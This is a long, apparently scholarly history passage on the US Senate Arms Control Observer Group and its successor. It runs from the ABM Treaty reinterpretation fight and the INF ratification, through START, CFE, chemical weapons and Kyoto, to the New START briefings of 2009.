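It took the senators many months to change the administration's mind. Frye (1986) reported in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* that the Senate had custody of the relevant papers by November 1986. Frye credited the persistence of Nunn and the Maine Republican William Cohen, with support from Lugar and Pell. Nunn, Lugar and Pell were all co-chairmen of the Observer Group, but their senior committee posts probably gave them more leverage than the group did. The Congressional Research Service dates the access agreement to February 1988, but Nunn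 was already analysing the ABM papers in March 1987, so that date fits the later agreement on the INF record.

By February 1987 the Democrats had won control of the Senate and Nunn was chairman of the Armed Services Committee. That month, amid press reports that Reagan was leaning towards expanded SDI tests, Nunn warned him by letter that an abrupt change in interpretation of the ABM Treaty "would provoke a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". Reagan put off the decision until the State Department had finished another legal study.

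### Nunn's study

Nunn presented his own findings in speeches to the Senate on 11, 12 and 13 March. He began with the hearings and debate of 1972, which he said showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood they were approving a ban on developing and testing mobile and space-based weapons of any technology. He had found no statement that explicitly supported the administration, and he accused Sofaer of omitting key testimony, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Most of this material was unclassified, so anyone could check it. The next day Sofaer conceded that his review of it had been "incomplete".

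Nunn was more cautious about the secret record. According to the Los Angeles Times article *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, he acknowledged "some ambiguities" but did not think they were enough to show that the Nixon administration had made one agreement with the Soviet Union in private and presented a different one to the Senate. He found "substantial and credible information" that the Soviets had accepted the ban. On 20 May he put a longer analysis into the *Congressional Record*.

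Published extracts support his account of what the Americans had wanted. In a signed directive, Nixon had told his negotiators to seek a ban on all mobile systems, whatever their technology, while protecting a secret American programme to test lasers at fixed land sites. William Sims, the lawyer who had compiled the record for Sofaer, thought the record "compelling in its support of the narrow interpretation".

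It was harder to prove that the Soviet negotiators had agreed to the narrow version, because the papers are largely American accounts of the meetings. Senator Pete Wilson, a California Republican, spent six hours reading them and concluded that the American negotiators had tried to get the narrow version, failed, and then told the Senate that they had succeeded. Nunn admitted that if this were true it would be "a first-class royal mess", because the Senate would have approved a different agreement from the one the two governments had made. But the Soviet Union had never claimed the freedom that Sofaer said its negotiators had won. Both governments had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years, and the Soviet Union was now insisting on it.

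Senators who followed the Geneva talks still disagreed about the ABM Treaty's meaning. Quayle, an observer since that February, defended the broad reading in a newspaper article in June. A letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Interpreting the ABM Treaty*, cited Nunn in reply. The Republican staff of the Foreign Relations Committee had also backed the broad reading in a draft study, whose findings appeared in the *Congressional Record* in May as *ABM Treaty Interpretation*.

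Sofaer issued another study that May. He still called the broad reading "fully justified", even though some Nixon officials had implied to the Senate that the narrow one was right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. He also argued that a president has wide latitude to depart from explanations that an earlier administration gave the Senate. Critics called this the "Sofaer doctrine". It mattered even to senators without strong views on laser weapons because, if it was right, they could not rely on what officials told them about any treaty.

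In response, Nunn and the Michigan Democrat Carl Levin proposed to forbid SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Senate approved a ban on money for such tests by 58 to 38, largely along party lines, according to the Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing*. A modified version became law in late 1987. The Foreign Relations Committee also issued a 106-page report against the reinterpretation and sent the full Senate a resolution by Joseph Biden of Delaware rejecting it.

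### What observers saw of the INF talks

The INF negotiations concerned ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union had aimed triple-warhead SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and the United States had stationed Pershing 2 ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles there in response. The talks had gone on intermittently since 1981, and for much of that time Moscow insisted on a package that also covered long-range weapons and missile defence.

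In February 1987 there was still little sign of a treaty, and anyone who had observed the Geneva talks since they opened in 1985 would have seen nearly two years of stalemate. That month Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet armed forces, told visitors from the Council on Foreign Relations that he doubted the talks could make progress in Reagan's last two years, although his government was willing to move on the whole package. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes a record of the conversation. At the end of the month Gorbachev separated the INF missiles from the package, and the talks sped up.

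On 15 September 1987, as Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met to deal with the remaining issues, Byrd told the Senate that the Observer Group had "diligently followed the details of the negotiations" and had received "very full cooperation" from the executive branch (Congressional Record, 1987). He expected the members' advice to be very valuable once the Senate took up a treaty.

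A member of the American delegation, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), remembered less contact with Congress. He recalled that the delegation had dealt throughout with "a core group of INF-cognizant senators" to ease the treaty's passage. But the process "didn't lend itself to casual congressional engagement", and until the endgame the talks often seemed to be on a "slow road to nowhere". Congressional interest rose only when a treaty was in sight.

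Byrd and the diplomat on the delegation may both be right. A few senators could have received full briefings while most others paid little attention, which was the problem the group's founders had set out to fix. Byrd had reason to praise the Observer Group, which he had helped create, and the diplomat, writing 25 years later, was openly impatient with the Senate. The diplomat did not say whether his core group was the Observer Group, though the two must have overlapped.

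It is harder to tell what observers pressed for during the talks, because neither man credits them with a particular provision. In the same September speech, Byrd said the Senate would judge a treaty mainly on whether the United States could verify Soviet compliance, and then on what it would mean for NATO, Japan and China. He also said senators might try to add something about the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Byrd was an ex officio observer, but after two and a half years of access he still would not commit his vote until he saw the details.

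Those details were settled very late. In an oral history published in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, the head of the INF delegation, described the extreme stress of the last stage and the long hours his staff worked. The delegations initialled the text at midnight on 6–7 December and flew with it to Washington, where Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on 8 December. Even a diligent observer can have had almost no time to study the final wording before the signing.

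### From signature to the Senate floor

The treaty banned the whole class of missiles and required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many as the United States. It also allowed each country to have inspectors in the other. The administration hoped for quick approval. Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reported in early 1988 that no more than a dozen senators opposed the treaty, and that even the hard-line conservatives did not believe they could defeat it.

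In September 1987, Nunn warned that he would demand the entire INF negotiating record unless the administration dropped its position on the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*. If a later president could use secret papers to reinterpret a treaty, senators who had not read those papers could not know what they were consenting to.

Another senator, writing in The New York Review of Books, observed that Sofaer and Nunn had each found support in the ABM negotiating record, so using it had "resolved nothing". He predicted that the INF Treaty would fail unless senators agreed not to use the negotiating record to argue about the treaty's meaning.

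After weeks of bargaining with Nunn, the State Department agreed in early 1988 to send the Senate the entire negotiating record except for internal American documents that the Soviet delegation had never seen. The Los Angeles Times reported the terms in *Pact Delay Threatened by Senators*. The exception covered the kind of papers that had been important in the ABM dispute, such as Nixon's instructions to his negotiators. The Senate created an Arms Control Treaty Review Support Office to store the documents and manage their use. The delegation member doubted that any senator ever read them.

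In its report of 14 April 1988, the Foreign Relations Committee warned against routinely reviewing negotiating records. If senators expected to see the record of every important treaty, it said, negotiators might become less candid and the Senate would be taking on "a considerable task with no clear purpose". The committee accepted that senators might need a record in particular cases.

The Senate's Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees each reviewed the INF Treaty. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on Foreign Relations, attacked it for letting the Soviet Union keep its warheads. Officials explained that the United States had insisted on that provision to protect its own stock of nuclear material and keep Soviet inspectors away from sensitive technology. Foreign Relations endorsed the treaty 17 to 2 after 21 days of hearings and debate, according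 to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*. Members of Congress meanwhile sent the administration hundreds of questions, many of them very complex, in dozens of packages.

In February, Byrd, Nunn, Pell, Warner and David Boren of Oklahoma visited five European capitals in nine days to consult allied governments. Byrd reported unanimous support for the treaty, according to Stars and Stripes (1988). Four of the five senators were observers, but the delegation looked more like one of committee leaders, since Nunn, Pell and Boren chaired the three committees reviewing the treaty.

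Nunn argued that flaws in the text, including a double negative in one clause, would leave the Soviet Union free to produce a key part of the SS-20. The delegation member thought the complaint was groundless and believed that Democrats wanted to be seen repairing a Republican president's treaty in an election year. American negotiators nevertheless returned to Geneva and settled the point in a very long session with their Soviet counterparts, who he recalled were puzzled and intensely irritated.

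The dispute over inspections was harder to attribute to politics. In May it emerged that the American and Soviet governments disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to see. Boren, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, and Cohen, its senior Republican, were still dissatisfied with the administration's assurances after a closed meeting. They recommended that the Senate wait, the Los Angeles Times reported in *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Byrd postponed the debate, which he had tentatively planned to open that week.

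Shultz then discussed the matter with Shevardnadze in Geneva. Afterwards he, Kampelman and Glitman spent several hours briefing senators on the result, and Byrd cleared the Senate's schedule for the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*. The delay had given the administration a strong reason to settle the terms before the treaty took effect, because holding Moscow to them would have been much harder once it was in force.

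Over nine days on the floor, senators defeated ten attempts to change the text of the INF Treaty, any of which would have forced new negotiations with the Soviet Union. Most of the remaining argument was over the resolution of ratification, among senators who all supported the treaty.

### The treaty interpretation condition

Biden had proposed a condition in the Foreign Relations Committee to prevent a repeat of the ABM dispute. Byrd and Cohen amended it on the floor, and the Senate adopted it on 26 May by 72 to 27. The condition, which the Congressional Research Service prints in full, has four parts:

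1. The United States must interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent.
2. That understanding rests first on the text of the treaty and the resolution of ratification, and then on the authoritative explanations that the president's representatives gave the Senate.
3. The United States may not adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a statute.
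4. If a question arises on which there was no common understanding, American law governs the answer.

Under these rules Sofaer's argument would have failed. The Nixon administration's testimony would have helped determine the ABM Treaty's meaning, and Reagan would have needed the agreement of the Senate or of Congress to change that meaning. The negotiating record is not on the list of sources, so senators would have much less reason to ask for it. The condition also gave legal weight to what officials told the committees in seeking consent, but not to what negotiators had told observers in private.

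The condition could not solve the problem Wilson had raised, because it bound only the United States. If the Soviet government had understood a provision differently, the United States would still have had one agreement with Moscow and another with the Senate.

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May by 93 to 5. Wallop, one of the original observers, voted against it. Reagan thanked Byrd and Dole but said the same day that he doubted the constitutionality of the provisions on interpretation. In a message of 10 June (Reagan Library 1988), he promised to keep to the interpretation of the treaty that his officials had presented. But he denied that the Senate could use a condition to change the rules by which courts interpret treaties, and pointed out that the Supreme Court might make the final decision.

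The administrations of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton were more accommodating and accepted the condition's principles. The Senate repeated the condition in its resolutions on all the major arms control agreements of the following decade, adding that it applied to every treaty. In 1996 the Justice Department used the condition's third part in a way its sponsors had not intended, citing the words about a statute to argue that both houses could approve a change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe by simple majorities. The Senate insisted on a two-thirds vote and added language in 1997 to rule out that argument.

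### Observers, committees and "easy approval"

The Senate approved the INF Treaty with 27 more votes than it needed, but the months before the vote were not easy. An official interviewed in an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers remembered that the treaty "did not enjoy smooth sailing", and blamed Nunn's campaign over the ABM Treaty and Quayle's over gaps in verification. Huber's *Epilogue* also found that the Senate took longer than most observers of the process had expected. Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, nonetheless says the Observer Group's link to the negotiators "leads to easy approval by the full Senate".

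Nunn and Quayle both belonged to the Observer Group, but their part in the delay does not prove that the group had failed to inform them. Nunn mainly worried that a later president could change the treaty's meaning, and briefings in Geneva could not have settled that. Quayle's complaint about verification does more to weaken the founders' case for the group, because they had hoped senators would raise such objections while the treaty was still being negotiated.

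Most of the Senate's work on the treaty after signature went through committee chairmen and party leaders, several of whom were also observers:

| Senator | Place in the Observer Group | Other post in 1988 | Part in the INF review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd | Ex officio | Majority leader | Delayed and then scheduled the debate; amended the interpretation condition |
| Nunn | Co-chairman | Chairman, Armed Services | Obtained the negotiating record; demanded changes in wording |
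| Pell | Co-chairman | Chairman, Foreign Relations | Led the committee that recommended approval |
| Quayle | Member from 1987 | Member, Armed Services | Pressed for tighter verification |
| Boren | Not a member in 1985 | Chairman, Intelligence | Sought delay over inspections |
| Cohen | Not a member in 1985 | Senior Republican, Intelligence | Sought delay over inspections; amended the interpretation condition |
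| Biden | Not a member in 1985 | Member, Foreign Relations | Proposed the interpretation condition |

The Observer Group's members got their formal powers over the treaty from their other Senate posts. A committee could hold hearings, question officials in front of the press and recommend conditions, and the majority leader could keep the treaty off the floor. The group could do none of these things. It may have helped Nunn and Pell ask better questions, but they would have led the review without it.

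The delegation member instead attributed the final speed to the Moscow summit at the end of May, which he thought forced the Senate to finish. He had feared that election politics would push the vote into 1989. Reagan invited Byrd and Dole to join him in Moscow for the exchange of ratification documents, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June.

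## 1989 to 2008: from START to an inactive working group

When George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, the Geneva talks had produced the INF Treaty but no agreement on long-range weapons or missile defence. On 13 April the Senate agreed to S. Res. 105, which the Congressional Record indexes as a resolution to "reconstitute and reauthorize" the Observer Group. It became the group's charter, and for the next 15 years the Senate changed the group by amending or extending the resolution.

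The Senate extended the group's charter on 27 October 1990 and 8 October 1992, each time within days of the end of a Congress, but did not make the group permanent.

The group had also grown to 20 senators, ten from each party, according to its August 1989 letterhead. All twelve members from March 1985 remained, and the eight newcomers included Carl Levin, Trent Lott of Mississippi, and George Mitchell, the new majority leader. Letters and memos in Dole's papers, in a packet headed *Agenda for Policy Lunch* (1989), suggest that senators wanted places. In May the Utah Republican Orrin Hatch asked to join, but an aide to Dole replied that the group had just expanded and had no vacancies. Hatch's office then asked whether he could travel in Dole's place when Dole stayed home. In September John Heinz of Pennsylvania thanked Dole for offering him his place on a trip, but had to campaign that week.

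The same packet includes a request dated 9 August from Byrd and Stevens, as co-chairmen, for Dole to authorise an aircraft for a trip to Geneva, Vienna and West Germany during the October recess. Nine members were interested. Over nine days, they would visit the American delegations to talks on strategic weapons, conventional forces, nuclear testing and chemical weapons, and consult the West German government. The testing talks were working on the stronger verification that two of the stalled 1970s treaties needed. The group had also planned a trip to Geneva and Vienna for late June. These plans do not prove that either trip took place.

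### Strategic arms

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The two presidents signed it on 31 July 1991, after nine years of talks.

Several observers had doubts about START long before the treaty was finished. During a tour of European capitals that Byrd led in February 1988, the senators warned the Reagan administration not to hurry the talks. Byrd called them "much more complex, difficult and dangerous" than those on intermediate-range missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Cite Pitfalls in Strategic Arms Talks*, and the senators wanted conventional weapons to come first. The founders of the Observer Group had wanted this kind of early warning, though the senators gave it to reporters during a trip about another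 treaty.

Two observers, Warner and Nunn, had a more definite effect two years later. On 22 February 1990 they told Bush that without a major arms control breakthrough, Congress would not keep paying for the rest of the American strategic programme, which included MX missiles on trains, a small mobile missile called Midgetman, large numbers of B-2 bombers and steady funding for missile defence. According to the State Department's official history of the negotiation, this warning led Bush to propose to Gorbachev on 20 March that they consider eliminating mobile missiles with several warheads under START, and all land-based missiles with several warheads in a later agreement. The second START treaty, signed in January 1993, included the broader ban but never took effect.

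In this case, two members of the group gave advice while the terms were still being negotiated, and the president changed his position. But they were also the senior members of the Armed Services Committee, and they were warning about what Congress would fund, so they could have given the same advice without the Observer Group. Following the talks for years may have helped them see which concession would matter most, but the official history does not connect their warning with the group.

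A senator outside the group could also affect the talks. In June 1989 Jesse Helms held up the confirmation of Richard Burt, whom Bush had chosen to lead the START delegation. The State Department's inspector general had rejected the allegations against Burt, some of them made by Helms. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the delegation might go to Geneva without a leader because of the delay.

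After the signing, a committee again did much of the detailed review. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed with the intelligence agencies that the United States could monitor most of START I well, but warned that the agencies would have less confidence about spare mobile missiles and about how many warheads some missiles actually carried. The Senate gave its consent on 1 October 1992, by 93 to 6.

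Roth's history for the Federation of American Scientists describes no advice that observers gave between the INF and START votes. Their influence may have left few traces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the group as a venue to "slowly foster support", where senators could feel that negotiators took their concerns seriously. Such gradual persuasion is plausible for START, since members had seven years to get used to the treaty's main ideas. But it is very hard to check, because a senator who gradually came to support the treaty would look much like one who had never objected.

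### Conventional forces

Talks on conventional forces in Europe opened in Vienna five weeks before the Senate passed S. Res. 105. The 16 members of NATO and the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were negotiating over weapons including tanks, armoured troop carriers, aircraft and helicopters. The chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, told the Los Angeles Times at the opening that the two sides were "not really that far apart".

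Byrd and Stevens had given the pace of these talks as a reason for their October trip. They wanted to see the American delegation in Vienna and the negotiators for the allies and the Warsaw Pact countries. This would have gone further than the contacts in Geneva, where observers met informally with one foreign delegation. Wider contact suited a treaty that 23 governments had to accept, because any of the others could object to a change that satisfied the Senate.

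The countries signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. Almost at once, the Soviet government claimed that about 3,500 pieces of equipment did not count towards its limits because they belonged to naval units. None of the other signatories agreed. The Bush administration refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union gave way, and finally submitted it on 9 July 1991.

While they waited, senators worked through the Foreign Relations Committee. On 20 March 1991 Joseph Biden chaired a subcommittee hearing, which the committee later printed as *The CFI Treaty* (1991). He suggested that the Senate approve the treaty at once, on condition that everyone accept the strict reading of the disputed article, so that Bush could tell Gorbachev he was ready to ratify as soon as Moscow agreed. Biden compared the Soviet argument with the Reagan administration's broad reading of the ABM Treaty,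 and said that this time the Senate and the administration were on the same side. He was apparently the only senator there when the hearing opened, since he told the witnesses that the others were absent because of another hearing and not "for lack of interest".

Biden was not on the Observer Group's 1989 list, and he did not mention the group in opening the hearing. At a later session, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he credited NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, with explaining strategy to many senators on their travels in Europe. The group's part in this treaty is therefore unclear beyond the visits it planned. During the floor debate, one senator complained about how the Senate was carrying out its advice and consent role. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Debate on the Resolution of Ratification* includes his amendment, which would have kept the United States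 out of the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet Union was not violating it.

### Chemical weapons

Observers' work on chemical weapons is the hardest to trace. The Geneva negotiations were on the list for the October 1989 trip. On 23 October, a week after the recess, a senator wrote in the Congressional Record (1989) that it was "imperative that the talks in Geneva be energized" before the spread of chemical weapons outran any agreement. Nothing connects the statement with the trip, and many senators were worried about chemical weapons after Iraq used poison gas in the 1980s.

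The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, opened for signature in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it until April 1997. By then 8 of the 20 observers of 1989 had left the Senate, including Nunn, Pell, Dole and Gore. Such turnover weakens any scheme that relies on educating particular senators. A bilateral treaty such as the INF Treaty can reach a vote within six months of signature, but a convention among more than a hundred governments may take so long that many of the senators who followed it have left.

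Lott was still there and had become majority leader. He announced his support on the day of the vote, after Bill Clinton promised in a letter to withdraw from the convention if it helped other countries acquire chemical weapons. The president made the concession that won him over at the end, as presidents had made most concessions to senators before 1985.

### Two copies of the model in 1997

The Senate also used observers for two other subjects in the 1990s. The results differed so much that they help separate the effect of attending talks from the effect of what negotiators agreed to.

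The first was NATO enlargement. In 1997 the alliance was preparing to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. New members join by a protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty, so the Clinton administration needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve. The Senate created a NATO Observer Group that year, according to NOTUS's *The Senate’s NATO Backstop Is About to Lose Its Biggest Champions*. The group was voluntary and had no basis in law. It has lapsed and revived several times since, most recently in 2018.

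The Senate approved the three new members by a large majority in April 1998, after senators had followed the process from early on. The founders of the original Observer Group had hoped for this sequence. But Clinton and the Republican leaders in Congress already wanted enlargement in 1997. The United States was not negotiating with a hostile government, and the protocols were short, so the main questions were whom to admit, what it would cost and how Russia would react. The observers could help organise existing support but should not be credited with creating it.

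The second subject was climate change, where the outcome was nearly the opposite. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate set up a World Climate Convention Observer Group in 1991, and members of Congress and their staff joined the American delegations to the United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro and its preparatory meetings. In October 1992 the Senate easily approved the resulting framework convention, which set no binding limits on emissions.

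The next round of negotiations, leading to a conference at Kyoto in December 1997, was meant to produce binding limits on emissions. In July 1997 the Senate passed S. Res. 98 by 95 to 0. Byrd, who had helped found the Observer Group, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored it. The Byrd-Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound industrial countries to limit their emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period.

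Senate leaders also appointed a bipartisan group to monitor the climate talks and report back. Hagel was among the senators who went to Kyoto. The protocol adopted there set targets only for industrial countries, so it did not meet the Senate's first condition. The United States signed it on 12 November 1998, but Clinton never submitted it for a vote.

Observing the Kyoto negotiations did not produce support for the agreement. Hagel attended and remained an opponent. The Senate had also used observers for the 1992 convention, which it approved, so the content of the two agreements more likely explains the difference. Byrd-Hagel did come closer in one respect than the Observer Group ever had to the advice the Constitution mentions, because the whole Senate voted publicly on a position while the terms were still open. American negotiators knew months in advance what the Senate would reject.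 They could not persuade developing countries to accept commitments, and the administration signed anyway.

Early objections from Congress could change an agreement when other governments were willing to negotiate a new one. In 1988 the United States and other countries adopted a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica. Congress objected in a joint resolution that the convention might encourage mining, and called for an agreement to protect the environment instead. Governments negotiated one, and the Senate approved it on 7 October 1992. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a form of consultation, though one that did not depend on observers.

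### The change of March 1999

On 25 March 1999, Lott, by then majority leader for almost three years, submitted S. Res. 75 to turn the Observer Group into the National Security Working Group. Mike Enzi of Wyoming brought it up later that day, and the Senate agreed to it without debate or a recorded vote (Congressional Record, 1999). Any senator could have stopped it by objecting, but nobody did.

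The new group's members were to be official observers on American delegations to negotiations on three subjects:

- the reduction, limitation or control of conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them;
- the reduction, limitation or control of missile defences;
- export controls, meaning the rules on which weapons and sensitive technologies companies may sell abroad.

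The resolution raised the group's spending limit from $380,000 to $500,000 and barred it from investigating espionage or other matters under the Intelligence Committee's jurisdiction. The resolution also encouraged members to consult foreign legislators, including those in both houses of the Russian parliament. The lower house, the State Duma, had still not approved the second START treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1996, so the next nuclear reductions depended partly on Russian lawmakers.

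**Missile defence.** Observers had already followed this subject in Geneva. From 15 to 17 March 1999, the week before Lott's resolution, the Senate debated and passed a bill by Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, which made it national policy to deploy a missile defence of the whole country. The ABM Treaty barred such a defence. In September 1997 the Clinton administration had signed three agreements with Russia and other former Soviet states that would have strengthened the treaty, but had not sent them to the Senate. Helms, now chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, gave Clinton until 1 June 1999 to do so, as Spring (1999) reported in *The White House End Run (Again) Around the Senate*, an article for the Heritage Foundation. Senators who wanted missile defences had good reason to want to be present at any further talks about limiting them.

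Export controls had become a subject of alarm because of China. A House select committee was investigating how China had acquired American military technology. In its published findings, which the Acronym Institute reprinted, the committee blamed American and international export control policies for helping China do so. For example, foreign brokers and insurers of satellite launches had obtained controlled space and missile technology outside the licensing system for manufacturers. In the same month, newspapers reported suspected Chinese spying at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Lott gave no explanation on the floor, but given the timing, these events probably prompted both the export control clause and the ban on espionage inquiries.

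Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, announced the membership on 29 April. They said the group had 20 members but named only 19, ten Republicans and nine Democrats. Cochran and Byrd became administrative co-chairmen. The other co-chairmen were Stevens and Jon Kyl of Arizona for the Republicans, and Levin and Biden for the Democrats. Six of the twelve observers from March 1985 were still members, but the group now included Helms, who had voted against the INF Treaty.

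The two leaders presented the group differently. Lott described it as a bipartisan body "to address national security threats and responses" and said the Senate was about to "enhance its oversight" of negotiations. He was especially pleased by the prospect of working with foreign legislators, including members of the Israeli Knesset. Daschle mentioned the Observer Group, which Lott did not, and hoped that the new group, "like the old", would let senators deal with these matters in a non-partisan way. The founders had spoken in 1985 of easing the approval of treaties, but neither leader did.

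### Whether the change downgraded arms control

Roth believes that Lott wanted to "further diminish the Senate's focus and expertise on arms control issues". In support, he describes a Senate that had turned against arms control, citing stalled talks with Russia and the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear explosions. The rejection cannot have contributed to the change, because it came on 13 October 1999, almost seven months after the Senate created the Working Group.

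The resolution itself gives little support to Roth's reading, and it does not suggest that Lott meant to downgrade arms control. Arms control came first on its list of subjects, members remained official observers, and the spending limit rose by almost a third. The ban on espionage inquiries kept the group out of the year's most distracting controversy. Byrd, Kennedy, Levin and Biden, all supporters of arms control, joined the new group, and none of them had objected on 25 March.

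Roth's view of the mood is more convincing. After the Republicans won control of the Senate in 1994, its leadership included many members who distrusted negotiated limits and preferred military responses to the spread of missiles. Dropping "arms control" from the name fitted that outlook, and so did the choice of Cochran, whose missile defence bill had just passed. Kyl, a new co-chairman, organised Republican votes against the test ban that autumn. The vote came too late to explain the changes to the group, but it suggests that arms control was losing support in the Senate before and after March 1999.

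The evidence fits a change in the group's purpose better than a downgrade. In 1985 the founders expected to help an administration whose goals they mostly shared. By 1999 the majority leader was giving senators a way to monitor an administration that many of his members did not trust, particularly over missile defence. The same rights of access could serve both purposes. The Working Group could do nothing about the test ban, because governments had finished negotiating it in 1996.

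### The Bush years

The Senate extended the group's authority on 27 October 2000. In late 2000 the Congressional Research Service listed it and the climate group as two of at least two active groups of Senate observers. The list left out the NATO group, possibly because that group had lapsed after the 1998 vote, but the list was not meant to be complete.

George W. Bush had little interest in long negotiations over weapons. In December 2001 he announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, ending the dispute that was the main reason missile defence had been added to the group's mandate. He first planned to cut long-range nuclear weapons without a formal treaty. In March 2002 Biden and Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell, insisting that any agreement with Russia go to the Senate as a treaty. Both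 had been named to the Working Group in 1999, but they wrote on behalf of the committee, which would receive any such treaty.

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, after about half a year of talks. It limited each country to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty was only a few pages long and had no verification rules of its own. Observers would have had little time to follow the talks and little text to study. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 2003. One of its conditions required the president to report each year on warhead numbers, planned reductions and efforts to improve verification. The Acronym Institute notes that these reports were to go to the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. The Senate could have had them sent to the Working Group too, if it had expected the group to follow the treaty.

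In the Congress of 2003–04 the Senate widened the group's mandate again with S. Res. 480. The resolution let the group study any national security issue that the two party leaders jointly chose and take part in international forums, according to the summary on LegiList, a legislative tracking site. It also extended the group's authority to the end of 2006. The broader mandate did not give the members more to do, because the administration was negotiating few binding agreements. Roth calls the group "relatively dormant" for nearly all of Bush's presidency. Whether it would observe treaty talks again depended on the next president opening some.

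## 2009 to 2010: briefings and visits during the New START talks

Barack Obama opened arms control negotiations with Russia soon after taking office. START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and the inspections that let the United States and Russia check each other's long-range nuclear forces would end with it. The two governments negotiated a successor, New START, in about a year, compared with nine years for START I. Senators used the Working Group to follow the talks, and its administrative co-chairman, Jon Kyl, became the treaty's leading critic.

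### How the group came back

Republicans were the first to raise the Senate's role in the talks. At a Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 26 March 2009, Richard Lugar raised the Observer Group's history with Rose Gottemoeller, Obama's choice to lead the American negotiators. Kyl, by now the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, wrote to her on 1 April. He asked for briefings to start as soon as the Senate confirmed her, so that members could understand the administration's positions "in real time" and respond to them. The next day, the State Department promised that she would give "regular and complete briefings" to the Working Group and to the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees. Kyl later put both letters in the Congressional Record.

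Dole and Byrd had proposed the original group, and Reagan's officials had agreed to it. Kyl, repeating Lugar's claim, wrote instead that the Senate had created it at Reagan's request. As a Republican asking a Democratic administration for access, Kyl had good reason to cite a Republican president.

The talks moved quickly. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, met in London on the day Kyl wrote his letter. Arms Control Wonk's *START Follow On Sessions* (2009) lists a meeting of the chief negotiators in Rome on 24 April and full rounds in Moscow on 19–20 May and in Geneva on 1–3 June. On 8 June Kyl told the Senate that the administration was heading for an avoidable confrontation and would have to "reverse course quickly" if it wanted senators on board from the beginning. Ten days later Gottemoeller gave the Foreign Relations Committee a closed briefing, which the committee lists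 as *Treaty Negotiations with Russia* (2009).

On 6 July Obama and Medvedev signed a framework for the treaty. Each country would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,500 and 1,675, and its missiles and bombers to between 500 and 1,100. The range for missiles and bombers was so wide that most of the bargaining over them remained to be done.

Accounts differ on when the Working Group resumed its meetings. Roth's history for the Federation of American Scientists dates the revival from the July framework. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Expenditures by Committees* (2013) that the briefings started "at the very beginning of the negotiation process". The two dates are only a few months apart, but the presidents agreed on the size of the cuts between them. If Roth's date is right,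 the group first met after the presidents had made that decision, which Kyl objected to more than almost any other.

### The briefings in Washington

Levin or John Kerry, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the meetings. Nobody has published how many there were. Levin spoke of "a series of briefings and meetings". When Senator Rand Paul tried to cut the group's funding in 2013, he complained that it kept no public records of its meetings or staff.

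Gottemoeller was scheduled to brief the group on 8 October 2009. The day before, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis obtained a memo that Kyl's staff had circulated in preparation. In Arms Control Wonk's *Dead Hand, START and Strategy Stability* (2009), Lewis reports that the staff complained of receiving a draft treaty without its verification protocol. Lewis, who supported a new treaty, thought they were implying that the administration never intended to negotiate a protocol, which he doubted. The week before, the Senate Republican Policy Committee had released a paper that urged extending START I in place of "a Bad Treaty".

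Republican members could therefore come to the briefing with arguments against the treaty already prepared. The observers of 1985 had also prepared, but their leaders had wanted an agreement. The group could not count on much privacy, since the memo appeared on a public blog a day before a closed meeting. However, Lewis quoted only arguments from it, not secret information.

### Two senators in Geneva

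Only two senators travelled to observe the talks, by Roth's count, compared with the ten who went to the opening of earlier talks in March 1985. Kyl went in November 2009 with Dianne Feinstein of California, the Democratic chairman of the Intelligence Committee. The Senate was debating health insurance at the time, which may have kept others at home.

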